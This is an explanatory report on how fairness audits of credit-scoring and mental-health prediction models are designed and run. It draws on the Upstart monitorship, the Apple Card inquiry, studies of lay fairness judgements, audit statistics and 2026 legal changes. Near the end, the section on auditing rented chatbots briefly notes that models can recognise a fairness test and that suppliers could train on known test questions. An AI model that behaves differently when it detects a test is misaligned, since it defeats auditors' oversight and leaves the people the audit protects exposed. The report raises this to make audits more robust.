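In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people in Glasgow without AI training to make the choices that an auditor usually makes. Each participant examined a simple credit model built from an old German dataset of 1,000 applicants. They chose which of the 20 details in an applicant's file the fairness test should protect, picked a measure of fairness for each, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept. They explained their reasoning aloud during the sessions, which took nearly two hours.

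The main results cover 26 of the 30 participants. Luo and colleagues excluded the other four because those participants judged the model by whether it used the right information to assess who could afford a loan, not by its results for different groups. Excluding them suited a study of how people assess outcomes, but it makes the sample less useful for estimating how many people would want outcomes assessed at all.

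Specialists who test models on this dataset usually check for bias by age, sex and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The 26 participants chose an average of six details each that they wanted protected. Most included those three, but 15 also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants, and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. One participant called the use of telephone records "just nonsense". Some of these details may help to predict repayment, but the participants wanted the lender to have a good reason for each piece of information it used, as well as to avoid discriminating on legally protected grounds.

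Their choice of measures differed from usual practice too:

| Measure | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing one detail in a file, such as age, leaves the decision the same | 31 |
| A measure of their own | Usually a combination of listed measures | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | People with good credit are approved equally often in every group | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Approval rates are equal among applicants who are alike in relevant ways | 18 |
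| Consistency | Similar applicants get the same decision | 18 |
| Equalised odds | Both kinds of error are equally common in every group | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Approval rates are equal in every group | 0 |

None of the participants chose demographic parity, the standard behind the adverse impact ratio, so equal approval rates across groups would not have convinced them that a lender was fair.

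Counterfactual fairness, the most popular choice, has a serious weakness. In this exercise, it meant that changing one detail in a file, and nothing else, should not change the decision. Any model that isn't given the applicant's sex passes that test for sex, even if it overestimates women's risk, as happened with the American platform's loans. Participants who chose this measure wanted to stop irrelevant details from influencing the decision, and may not have known that it could miss this problem.

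Participants also set strict limits, mostly below 6%. For example, the average limit was 3.2% for equalised odds between foreign and other workers. By comparison, the four-fifths rule allows a shortfall of 20%, and developers often accept a gap of about 10%. However, Luo and colleagues asked how much "unfairness" people would accept, wording that encourages low answers, and the question included no downside to strict limits, such as higher interest rates.

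A strict limit also requires a lot of data. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants from each of two groups, and an auditor examines 100 applications from each. Chance alone will produce a gap in approval rates of more than five percentage points about 40% of the time. With so few files, the auditor would often fail a lender that had treated both groups equally.

### When people accept a gap

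People may tolerate a gap between groups if they think it has a good explanation. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested this with 85 people, most of whom knew something about machine learning. The participants read about an AI system that detects cancer in patients of two unnamed races. In one version, a model trained only on the first race was right 88% of the time, and a model trained only on the second was right 78% of the time. The participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

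- one that was right 88% of the time for both races
- one that was right 83% of the time for both
- one that kept the difference, at 88% and 78%.

When the separate models for each race were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the separate models differed by ten points, participants on average rated the system that kept the difference as the fairest, even though the equal-accuracy system would have helped one race without hurting the other. The gap in ratings was small enough that chance may explain part of it. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models as a starting point and judged the final system against it. Participants may also have doubted that a system could do so much better for one race than the model built for that race.

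The amount of training data also affected the ratings. When the race with worse results had supplied less data, participants no longer clearly preferred to keep the gap. They were more willing to accept it when that race had supplied more data, which suggested that its cancers were harder to detect. Borrowers might similarly distinguish between a group that defaults more often and one whose credit files are too thin to judge. An audit report that gives only the size of a gap omits its cause, which these participants seemed to care about.

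The experiment is weak evidence about borrowers. Tong and colleagues recruited partly through a university engineering department and kept only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. They say the scenario could be about creditworthiness instead of cancer. But patients and hospitals both want a correct diagnosis, while a loan applicant may welcome an error that gets them the loan.

Lay people and experts sometimes agree. In *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), members of the public assessed 13 AI systems used in government, each rating up to three. On a five-point scale, they rated the risk of a mistake at 4.33 for detecting immigration fraud and 3.20 for managing renewable energy. Their ratings broadly matched the severity of harm the researchers had assigned to each system, but this is limited evidence that the public agrees with experts in general.

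About 74% of the same participants disagreed that AI should base decisions only on objective data, and 79% wanted it to take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities. This seems to conflict with the Glasgow participants' preference for decisions that stay the same when someone's age or sex changes. One reason may be that Jackson and colleagues asked about a general principle, while Luo and colleagues asked about particular details in a loan file. Jackson and colleagues had also shown their participants a video about AI bias and a worked example featuring a compassionate social worker, which may have made them more likely to want backgrounds considered.

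### What lenders and clinicians say

Many people who build credit models think a model is fair if it doesn't know the applicant's sex. Between August 2023 and February 2024, a researcher interviewed 25 executives, data scientists, investors and others involved with lending apps in poorer countries. Most either held this view or gave fairness little thought when designing their models. Some said their app was fair because anyone with a phone could use it, which overlooks women who have no phone of their own.

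Others defined fairness as accuracy. One chief executive argued that a model is biased if it keeps making the same kind of mistake about women, but not if it correctly gives them lower scores because they have less money. He added that a loan someone can't repay may leave them worse off. His argument is close to the case for calibration. But a company that never records gender can't directly check whether its scores are calibrated for women, so its claim to be fair depends on trusting the model.

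Only one of the 25 interviewees described a specific measure of fairness. That person's company compared its profit from each group with the risk that group posed, much like the American platform's profit test. Some interviewees said that investors' demands for growth left little money for fairness checks. More than 160 people were invited to take part, and those who accepted may have been more comfortable discussing fairness than those who didn't.

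None of the interviewees defined fairness as equal approval rates, so the lenders and the Glasgow participants agreed on that point. Both groups also believed that ignoring a trait is fair. They disagreed about which other information to use. Lenders generally want to use whatever predicts repayment, while many of the participants objected to using details that seemed irrelevant or amounted to a judgement on an applicant's choices.

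Clinicians can tell an auditor which records to distrust, as clinicians at GGzE did with the suicide-prevention questionnaire. Without their warning, an auditor might treat a missing questionnaire as a random gap in the data.

### The Apple Card complaints

The best-known public dispute about a credit algorithm began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter about the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs. He said his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was 10 times his wife's. Goldman Sachs replied that it did not know applicants' gender or marital status when it made credit decisions.

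New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit characteristics had similar results. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if one has only been an authorised user of the other's cards.

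The couples compared two people in one household and thought that shared finances should lead to similar limits, while the regulator compared many men and women with similar credit records. As with the personal-loan platform, the regulator's comparison can't show whether the model overestimated the risk of women as a group.

The department did criticise the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had damaged customers' trust. Customers had struggled to find out why they received their credit limit. A clear explanation might have told some of them that the difference came from their credit history, but checking whether other women had a similar problem required the investigation.

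### Whose view should count

People usually judge a system more kindly when it favours them, although Hansson complained on his wife's behalf after receiving a favourable decision himself. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by never telling participants how the model would rate them. A lender that surveyed only approved customers or only refused applicants would probably get skewed results, so it makes more sense to ask people before they know the decision.

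People may still disagree. Seven of the 26 Glasgow participants wanted their own measure for gender, and they did not all define it the same way. Ten of the 26 changed their priorities during the session, so a quick survey may not capture what people would conclude after more thought.

An earlier method, EARN Fairness, is meant to turn such differences into a group decision. Its name stands for four steps: explain the measures, ask each person which they prefer, review the choices together, and negotiate a joint one. Luo and colleagues warn that negotiation can end in deadlock and is hard to organise for large groups. Negotiation also doesn't remove prejudices that most of the group share. Choosing the most popular answer would be quicker, but a majority could then decide that a minority's problem was not worth testing for.

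The research also leaves out many of the people affected. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United States. Criminal justice was the most common subject, and almost all the evidence came from Western democracies. The Glasgow study's 30 recruits represented ten nationalities, but 27 were under 40 and nearly all had a degree. Women who borrow through phone apps in Kenya or India might object to different things, such as the app reading their contacts.

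Patients would face a further difficulty if researchers repeated the Glasgow exercise with a suicide-risk model, because they may disagree about whether a high-risk label is good or bad for them. Nearly all credit applicants agree that getting the loan is the favourable decision. A patient who expects a supportive phone call may want the model to miss as few people as possible, while one who has been held in hospital against their will may care more about false alarms. An auditor would need to ask patients what they expect to happen after a warning before asking which errors should be equal.

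## How a fairness audit is carried out

Between 2020 and 2024, Upstart gave an outside auditor, Relman Colfax, unusually full access to its lending model, and the auditor published its methods. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes the dispute that led to the audit. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, had argued that lenders who considered an applicant's education charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the Center and the Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax. An audit of a mental-health service would follow much the same steps, but the data and the consequences of the model's errors would be different.

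### Scope, groups and data

Upstart's model estimates each applicant's chances of defaulting or repaying early, a pricing program turns those estimates into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if the rate is below a partner bank's maximum. If the model overestimates one group's risk, a bank with a low maximum will refuse many applicants from that group, while a bank with a high maximum will lend to them at a higher rate. Relman Colfax therefore tested the risk estimates, the interest rates and the approvals.

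The auditor, Relman Colfax, did not test Upstart's marketing or its treatment of existing borrowers. It also left out applicants who failed every partner bank's requirements, such as a minimum credit score, because Upstart's model had never assessed them. A lender could pass an audit with these limits and still turn away one group at an earlier stage. Relman Colfax checked for this and found that the banks' requirements hardly changed the mix of applicants.

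A mental-health service has to decide whether to audit only the model or also what staff do with its scores. If a suicide-risk model works equally well for two groups but nurses make follow-up calls only in English, an audit of the model alone would find nothing wrong. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to define the population the model will assess and to limit their conclusions to the people they managed to sample.

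Credit law lists the groups a lender's auditor should compare. Relman Colfax compared groups by race, national origin, sex and age, dividing age at 62 because federal credit rules define "elderly" as 62 or older. A mental-health service may need to add groups that no law lists, such as patients who need an interpreter. Auditors can also combine traits. When Coots and colleagues split borrowers by both race and sex, they found that men were less profitable than women within each racial group.

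To audit a lender, the auditor then needs data on applications, decisions, prices and repayments. Relman Colfax also built a working copy of Upstart's model to test changes, and planned to confirm promising results in the company's own system. To audit a clinic, the auditor needs every patient's score, the action staff took and what happened afterwards, which may be in another hospital's records. If the clinic saves scores only for the patients it flagged, the auditor cannot count the ones it missed. Singh and colleagues note that outsiders who can only submit test cases may have to buy data or carry out surveys, so it is important to know in advance how many people they need.

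### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, except on mortgage applications. The rule keeps this information from the people and programs that make lending decisions, but also from the auditors who need it to detect discrimination.

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It begins with census figures on the race of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

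P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives two products in the ratio of three to one, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 75%.

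If an applicant has a 75% probability of being Black and a 25% probability of being white, Relman Colfax would count them as three-quarters of a Black applicant and a quarter of a white one. Other auditors assign people to a group only if the probability passes a cut-off such as 80%. Coots and colleagues weighted borrowers by probability, then repeated their analysis using each borrower's most likely race and got similar results.

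BISG works badly for some people. A woman who takes her husband's surname may appear to belong to his ethnic group, and a Black applicant with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb will probably count as white. Relman Colfax did not test outcomes for American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants, because BISG estimates for them are too unreliable.

Even for larger groups, mistakes in estimating applicants' race can hide a gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, the auditor will measure approval rates of 57% and 48%, a ratio of 0.84. The measured gap is nine percentage points, while the actual gap is 15.

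The measured gap may also be too large if BISG recognises Black applicants mainly in poor, segregated neighbourhoods and the lender refuses those applicants more often than other Black applicants. If the lender also offers mortgages, an auditor can check for error in either direction by comparing the BISG estimates with the race that mortgage customers stated.

A health service can ask patients their race or ethnicity, but some may not answer. GGzE's ethnicity records had too many gaps to use, and in the Kaiser Permanente study, patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate. An auditor should treat "not recorded" as a separate group and find out why the entries are blank.

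### Measures and the four-fifths rule

The choice of a fairness criterion depends on whether a flag leads to a penalty or to help. A lender's auditor will usually start with the adverse impact ratio for approvals. For prices, Relman Colfax used the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (protected group's average − comparison group's average) ÷ standard deviation across all applicants.

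To compare the prices two groups pay, an auditor can divide the difference between their average prices by the standard deviation, which measures how widely prices vary. If one group pays 1.2 percentage points more on average and the standard deviation is 6 points, the result is 0.2. Relman Colfax treated anything above 0.30 as large enough to matter. For a service that offers help, an auditor would start with sensitivity and calibration.

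Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and approves 600 from group A and 450 from group B. The approval rates differ by 15 percentage points, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.75. If the lender had approved group B at the same rate as group A, it would have approved another 150 applications.

A ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule of thumb from American employment law. Four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the rule in 1978 in their guidelines on hiring tests. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the government dropped them from its own hiring rules in July. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised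 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gave January 2027 as the planned effective date. If they are rescinded, auditors could still calculate the ratio, but the cut-off would lose its official backing.

The rule does not prove discrimination. It doesn't account for whether applicants could repay or how many applied, so the same approval rates produce the same result for 40 applicants as for 40,000. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has an approval ratio of 0.92 and passes easily, yet it refuses the second group five times as often.

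Relman Colfax used a stricter cut-off of 0.90 for Upstart. A credit modeller can change an automated model and measure the effect fairly precisely, so it makes sense to look for improvements even when the gap is small. With a hiring test, it is much harder to know whether a replacement would work. In early 2021, Upstart's ratios were unfavourable for Black applicants and women, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The firm stresses that such a gap is not in itself a violation. In its experience, it is not unusual for a credit model to show one for at least one group.

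At this stage Relman Colfax deliberately did not adjust for income or credit history, whereas New York's regulator compared Apple Card applicants with similar credit characteristics. An adjusted comparison is better at exposing a loan officer who treats similar people differently. But because it keeps the model's variables fixed, it can hide that different variables would predict repayment just as well with a smaller gap between groups.

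### Could the gap be due to chance?

Another 2,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much the result typically varies for this reason. For the lender in the example it is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 1,000) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap of 15 points is nearly seven times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The true gap probably lies between 11 and 19 points. If the lender had approved 24 of 40 applicants in one group and 18 of 40 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the standard error would be 11 points and the auditor could conclude very little.

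Hurlin and colleagues offer a general test that works for most of the common fairness criteria. The auditor counts the people in each combination of group and decision, works out how many there would be if group made no difference, and calculates

test statistic = sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected.

In the example, the lender approved 1,050 of 2,000 applicants, so equal approval rates would mean 525 approvals and 475 refusals in each group. All four observed numbers differ from these by 75, which gives a statistic of 45.1. A value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time if the true approval rates were equal. To test equalised odds instead, the auditor repeats the calculation separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted, adds the two results and uses a higher cut-off of 5.99.

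A statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the difference between approval rates of 60% and 59.4% would be statistically significant, but few people would consider it serious. Relman Colfax therefore looked for alternatives only when a gap was both statistically significant and larger than its thresholds.

Mental-health services usually have the opposite problem. Suppose 10,000 patients belong to one group, and 0.5% of them, or 50 people, attempt suicide during the period the audit covers. The model flagged 25 of the 50, a sensitivity of 50%. The standard error depends on the 50 cases and not on the 10,000 patients:

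√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 50) = 0.071.

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 14 points either way, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If the model finds 62% of cases in another, much larger group, the auditor can't rule out that it works equally well for both. But the model may instead be missing six more of every 50 at-risk patients in the smaller group than in the larger one.

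False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cases, because 9,950 patients did not attempt suicide. If the model flagged 5% of them, the margin of error would be only 0.4 percentage points. Auditors could therefore be very confident that false alarms are equally common in both groups, yet have almost no reliable evidence about missed cases, which are usually the more serious error.

Singh and colleagues provide formulas for planning the size of an audit. With equal numbers in two groups, each needs about

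n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance in A + variance in B) ÷ gap²

people. The first figure limits the risk of a false accusation to 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For approvals, each variance is the approval rate times the refusal rate. For sensitivity, it is the share of cases found times the share missed, divided by the share of patients who have the outcome.

A lender's auditor needs about 385 applicants from each group to detect the difference between approval rates of 60% and 50%. A clinic's auditor needs about 77,000 patients from each group to detect the difference between sensitivities of 60% and 50% when 0.5% of patients have the outcome. A service that sees 10,000 patients a year from each group would need nearly eight years to collect that many. With one year's data, the auditor would detect the gap only about one time in six.

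Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their records. They can also choose a more common outcome, such as any emergency visit for self-harm, though clinicians may record it less consistently across groups. Singh and colleagues recommend sampling more people from the group whose results vary more, so equal samples are not always best. If two groups have similar sensitivities, results will vary more in the group where the outcome is rarer.

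An outside auditor usually presumes that a model is fair until there is evidence otherwise, so a small audit will tend to clear an unfair model. Singh and colleagues suggest that an internal audit might reverse the presumption and require evidence that any gap is below a set tolerance. The test of the suicide model was inconclusive because 50 cases were too few for the outside auditor to show that the model is unfair or for the service to show that it is fair.

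The tolerance is a matter of judgement. Singh and colleagues mention one possible standard, the gap that existed before the model was introduced. Under that standard, a clinic could use a model that was no less fair than its own staff, which is reasonable only if the staff were acceptably fair.

### Tracing a gap to its causes

Once an auditor has found a gap, they can look for its cause by changing the data while leaving the model unchanged. Hurlin and colleagues give every applicant the same value for one variable, such as savings, then run the model and the fairness test again. If the gap is no longer significant, that variable is a candidate cause. Simply removing the most suspicious variable often doesn't work.

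They tried this on the German dataset of 1,000 loans that the Glasgow participants also examined. One decision tree, a model that sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, significantly favoured one sex even though sex was not one of its inputs. Six of its 14 variables were candidates. Five were ordinary credit variables, such as savings and credit history. The sixth was whether the applicant had a registered telephone, which had little connection with either sex or default.

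When Hurlin and colleagues treated everyone as having no telephone, the gap was no longer significant and the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. When they instead deleted savings or credit history and retrained the tree, the gap remained, probably because other variables took over the same role. More than half of the Glasgow participants had also identified the telephone as a detail that needed protecting. Their concern was justified here, though a simple check for proxies would have missed it.

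An auditor who tries many variables and values until the test passes may find a setting that works by luck, and a non-significant result from 1,000 loans doesn't prove equal treatment. Small technical choices also mattered a great deal. A decision tree with slightly different settings had shown no significant gap to begin with, so a lender's auditor needs to test the exact version in use.

Relman Colfax checked Upstart's variables for close proxies, which predict default solely or largely because they reveal a protected trait. It found none for race, national origin or sex. Some variables predicted whether an applicant was 62 or older, but they also seemed to predict default for other reasons. A lender can weaken a variable's link to age by, for example, treating all accounts older than ten years alike. The tests covered one variable at a time, but a machine-learning model can combine several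 harmless variables into a proxy. Black applicants still had a lower approval rate, which shows that a lender can pass a proxy test and still have a substantial gap in approvals.

The calibration of a lender's risk score can also provide evidence of bias. Regulators who can't see the score can still check its calibration by comparing default rates among borrowers who pay the same interest rate, as Coots and colleagues did.

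When an audit in a mental-health service finds a gap between groups, the auditor should look for the cause in the records first. They can check whether questionnaires are missing more often for one group, whether a different definition of the outcome changes the result, and whether the gap comes from one clinic. The pattern of errors can also help identify a remedy. If the model ranks a group's patients well but gives them all scores that are too low, recalibration may be enough. If it can't separate the patients at risk from the others in that group, the service needs better information about them.

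### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender with only 20 variables can combine them in more than a million ways and tune each resulting model differently, so nobody tests every possibility. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a program that searched for combinations that narrowed the gap without losing much accuracy, then retrained the model on each. The program produced "numerous" candidates, but the public report gives no count. The number matters because the best of several thousand models may have done well partly by chance. The auditor checked that improvements in the approval ratios were statistically significant.

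Relman Colfax ruled out any model that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90, significantly worsened an existing large gap or made predictions much less accurate for another group. But it would accept a small loss for a group that was doing well. In its example, a model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any deterioration would block the large benefit to Black applicants because of a trivial loss for women.

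The hardest question was how much accuracy Upstart should give up. Upstart measured accuracy by dividing its past loans into parts, training the model on all but one, and testing it on the part left out. It repeated this until it had tested the model on every part, then averaged the errors. Relman Colfax calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's scale. It proposed treating any alternative model within 10 points of Upstart's as accurate enough, since Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty about its own model.

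Two of the candidates show what was at stake:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, although Relman Colfax knew they were not. Upstart would have earned more under either alternative because it collects a fee for each loan, while the banks and investors that supply the money would have borne any loss. Model 4 would have approved more people who later defaulted, so it might have harmed borrowers too. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying future defaulters.

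Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its system before the analysis was finished. The auditor therefore asked the company to apply the 10-point principle, adjusted to each new model, whenever it updated its system. Upstart refused, arguing that this would make its models unacceptably inaccurate, though it adopted nearly all the auditor's other recommendations. The refusal that Better Markets criticised was therefore more about a rule for choosing future models than about one particular model. A joint statement, Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), also records the disagreement.

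Upstart could have raised a reasonable statistical objection. Its method compares two models on the same loans, which removes much of the variation that affects both, so a model can fall within the 10-point range and still be reliably worse. Similarly, a runner's times may vary by ten minutes with the weather, yet a rival who runs the same races can beat him by five minutes every time.

Relman Colfax's better argument is that a reliable difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five subsets of those later loans. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the auditor designed the alternative using data that included the later loans. Both models were also trained only on people Upstart had approved.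 Relman Colfax adds that some lenders accept a decline of up to 5% in a standard measure of accuracy in exchange for a fairer model.

Statistical tests can't determine how much profit a lender should give up for fairer approvals. If the lender sets a limit on lost accuracy after seeing the alternative models, it can set that limit just low enough to rule out a model it wants to avoid. An advocate could also choose a limit to suit their preferred outcome, so the parties would do better to agree on one before the search for alternatives begins. Relman Colfax warns that if an alternative must exactly match the original model's accuracy, lenders may rarely adopt one, however elaborate their testing.

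In a mental-health service, a change that helps one group of patients may harm another. Suppose a new model finds 30 of the 50 people at risk in a small group, up from 25, but 245 of the 500 at risk in a large group, down from 250. The total is still 275, but five people in the large group no longer get a call that might have helped them. The service may be able to avoid this trade-off by hiring another nurse and lowering the threshold for a call, or by collecting better data on the small group.

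A simpler model can be less fair than a more complex one. In *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 artificial hospital patients, with a built-in difference between men and women who were otherwise equally ill. They trained two models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. With logistic regression, the easier model to interpret, sensitivity differed by about 26 percentage points between men and women. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the difference was about 6 points, but accuracy was 70%, compared with 75% for logistic regression.

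To check whether chance could explain these gaps, Alu and colleagues used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels and counts how often a gap at least as large appears. One appeared in less than 1% of shuffles for logistic regression and 57% for the random forest. The random forest may still have been unfair, since both models learned from the same deliberately biased data and the sample was small. The patients were also imaginary, so the study demonstrates a method but provides little evidence about which type of model a real clinic should choose.

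### Decision, report and monitoring

The operator must then decide whether to keep the system, change it, limit its use or withdraw it. A lender may conclude that a gap reflects a real difference in risk and that no good alternative exists. A clinic may stop using a model for a group in which it performs badly, but those patients will still need another form of assessment.

A useful report names the version tested and the groups left out, gives a margin of error for each result, and explains why the operator rejected any fairer alternatives. Upstart's public reports explain the auditor's reasoning in detail but omit many exact results as commercially sensitive. Readers learn that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 but cannot judge how serious the shortfall was. The parties received a confidential version.

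Alu and colleagues propose a permanent record that links each prediction to the model version and the origin of the data, and also stores the fairness results. The record would let a hospital investigate a complaint months later. It would also create another sensitive file on every patient, so the hospital would need to restrict who could read it.

A lender can check approval rates every week, but it may wait years to learn who repaid a three-year loan. A clinic may know within months who attempted suicide, but it will have few cases. Both should therefore watch for early signs of trouble, such as a sudden fall in the share of one group that the model approves or flags, more missing data, or more frequent overrides by staff. Such signs can be a reason to repeat the full audit, though they don't prove that the model has become unfair. Relman Colfax recommends that all lenders test their models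 routinely, and that testing also cover marketing, which affects who applies.

### When a supplier can change the chatbot

A model update can make an audit's findings outdated, even when the lender controls the model. Upstart, for example, updated its model and made the alternative that Relman Colfax had proposed obsolete. A clinic that rents a chatbot has less control, because the supplier may change the underlying language model, safety filters or hidden instructions without notice. An audit from the previous month may then no longer describe the chatbot the clinic is using.

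The clinic's contract should require notice of changes to the model and, if possible, let the clinic stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one. The audit record should include the version, date, settings and full instructions, because a single sentence in a prompt can alter the result. The clinic should run the same set of vignette tests after every announced change and also on a schedule, because a sudden shift in the answers may be the only sign of an unannounced change.

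These tests also need to be large enough to detect a difference between groups. If a chatbot advises urgent help in 60% of replies to one group and 50% to another, the earlier formula again calls for about 385 replies per group. The replies should cover many different cases, since 385 replies about one case would reveal little about any other. Some cases should stay secret, because a supplier could train its product on known questions, and should resemble ordinary messages, because models can recognise a fairness test.

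Vignettes cover only the situations their writers thought of. With patients' consent, clinicians could also review a sample of real conversations from each group, with the patient's group hidden unless the text itself reveals it. They could then look for differences the vignettes missed, such as whether a chatbot recognizes one group's slang for suicide but not another's.

### What borrowers and patients can decide

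The agreement behind the Upstart audit required the auditor to consult the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the Center and the company before choosing its tests (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The two advocacy groups could therefore influence what the auditor looked for. They represented borrowers' interests, but borrowers themselves might have cared more about the price of a loan or about having to explain an unusual job.

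People affected by a system can contribute most where the audit depends on values or experience. They can say which harms the audit should cover, which groups it might overlook, which personal details a lender should not use and how large a gap between groups they would accept. Patients can explain what usually happens after a warning, and this determines which errors matter most. They can also write vignettes in their own words and judge whether a chatbot's replies would have helped.

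A vote can't answer technical questions such as whether 50 cases are enough or how often BISG misclassifies a person's race. But the auditor has to explain the consequences of each choice. For example, the Glasgow participants' favourite measure can miss the overcharging of women.

Borrowers and patients also have more influence if they take part before the auditor chooses the measures, and again when the operator weighs a fairer model against a more accurate one. Under the Upstart agreement, the advocates had a say in the tests but could not make the company accept the auditor's limit on lost accuracy. A future agreement could set that limit at the start and state what the lender must do if a fairer model meets it.

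## What the law requires of lenders and health providers

Upstart opened its model to an auditor under a private agreement, and no American statute would have required it to. As of December 2026, laws that require companies to check for bias are still rare. Many more forbid discrimination, or require companies to explain decisions, keep records or have a person supervise the system. A lender can explain every refusal and keep complete records without ever comparing its decisions across groups.

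| Rule | Duty to look for bias | Other main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B (credit) | None | Give reasons for refusals, keep records | Amended version: 21 July 2026 |
| US Fair Housing Act (home loans) | None, but a lender may have to justify an unequal effect | None specific to AI | Already in force |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Developer examines its data for bias | Documentation, human oversight, explanation | 2 December 2027 |
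| EU AI Act, medical devices | Same | Documentation, human oversight, outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| EU data protection law | None | Explain automated decisions | Already in force |
| US Section 1557 rule (health care) | Reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race | Reduce the risk of discrimination | 1 May 2025 |
| UK Consumer Duty (finance) | Monitor whether some groups of customers do worse | Act on poor outcomes | July 2023 |
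| Illinois therapy law | None | Keep therapy in the hands of licensed professionals | August 2025 |

### The change to American credit rules

Regulation B is the CFPB's rule for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The agency published amendments to the rule on 22 April 2026, and they took effect on 21 July. The final text is largely the same as the November 2025 proposal, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

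The amendments removed the regulation's "effects test", the older name for disparate-impact liability. A neutral-looking criterion now breaks the rule only if someone deliberately used it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a group. The old version did not expressly require lenders to test their models for gaps between groups, but they had a reason to, because an unexplained gap could lose them a lawsuit.

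The amendments also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. It used to cover a lender's acts and practices as well as its words. It now covers only statements and images directed at applicants or possible applicants, and only if the lender knows or should know that they would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Decisions about where to advertise or open a branch no longer count as discouragement by themselves, according to Cooley. A lender could therefore use software that shows its cheapest loans mostly to white people, and those who never saw the advertisement would not appear in an audit of its applicants. The National Consumer Law Center expects more of this "digital redlining". It notes that older civil-rights statutes still forbid deliberate exclusion by race, but plaintiffs must prove intent.

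The third change affects special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, though governments and non-profit organisations still can. Before this change, a for-profit lender that found a gap in an audit might have responded by setting up a programme that used these criteria.

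A separate rule of 1 May 2026 reduces the data that lenders to small businesses must report. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's web page on Regulation B, the new version no longer requires data on prices or reasons for refusal, and it excludes merchant cash advances and agricultural loans. The agency justifies the changes by saying that reporting costs could make credit more expensive and harder to get. Auditors will not be able to use these records to check whether businesses owned by women or minorities pay more.

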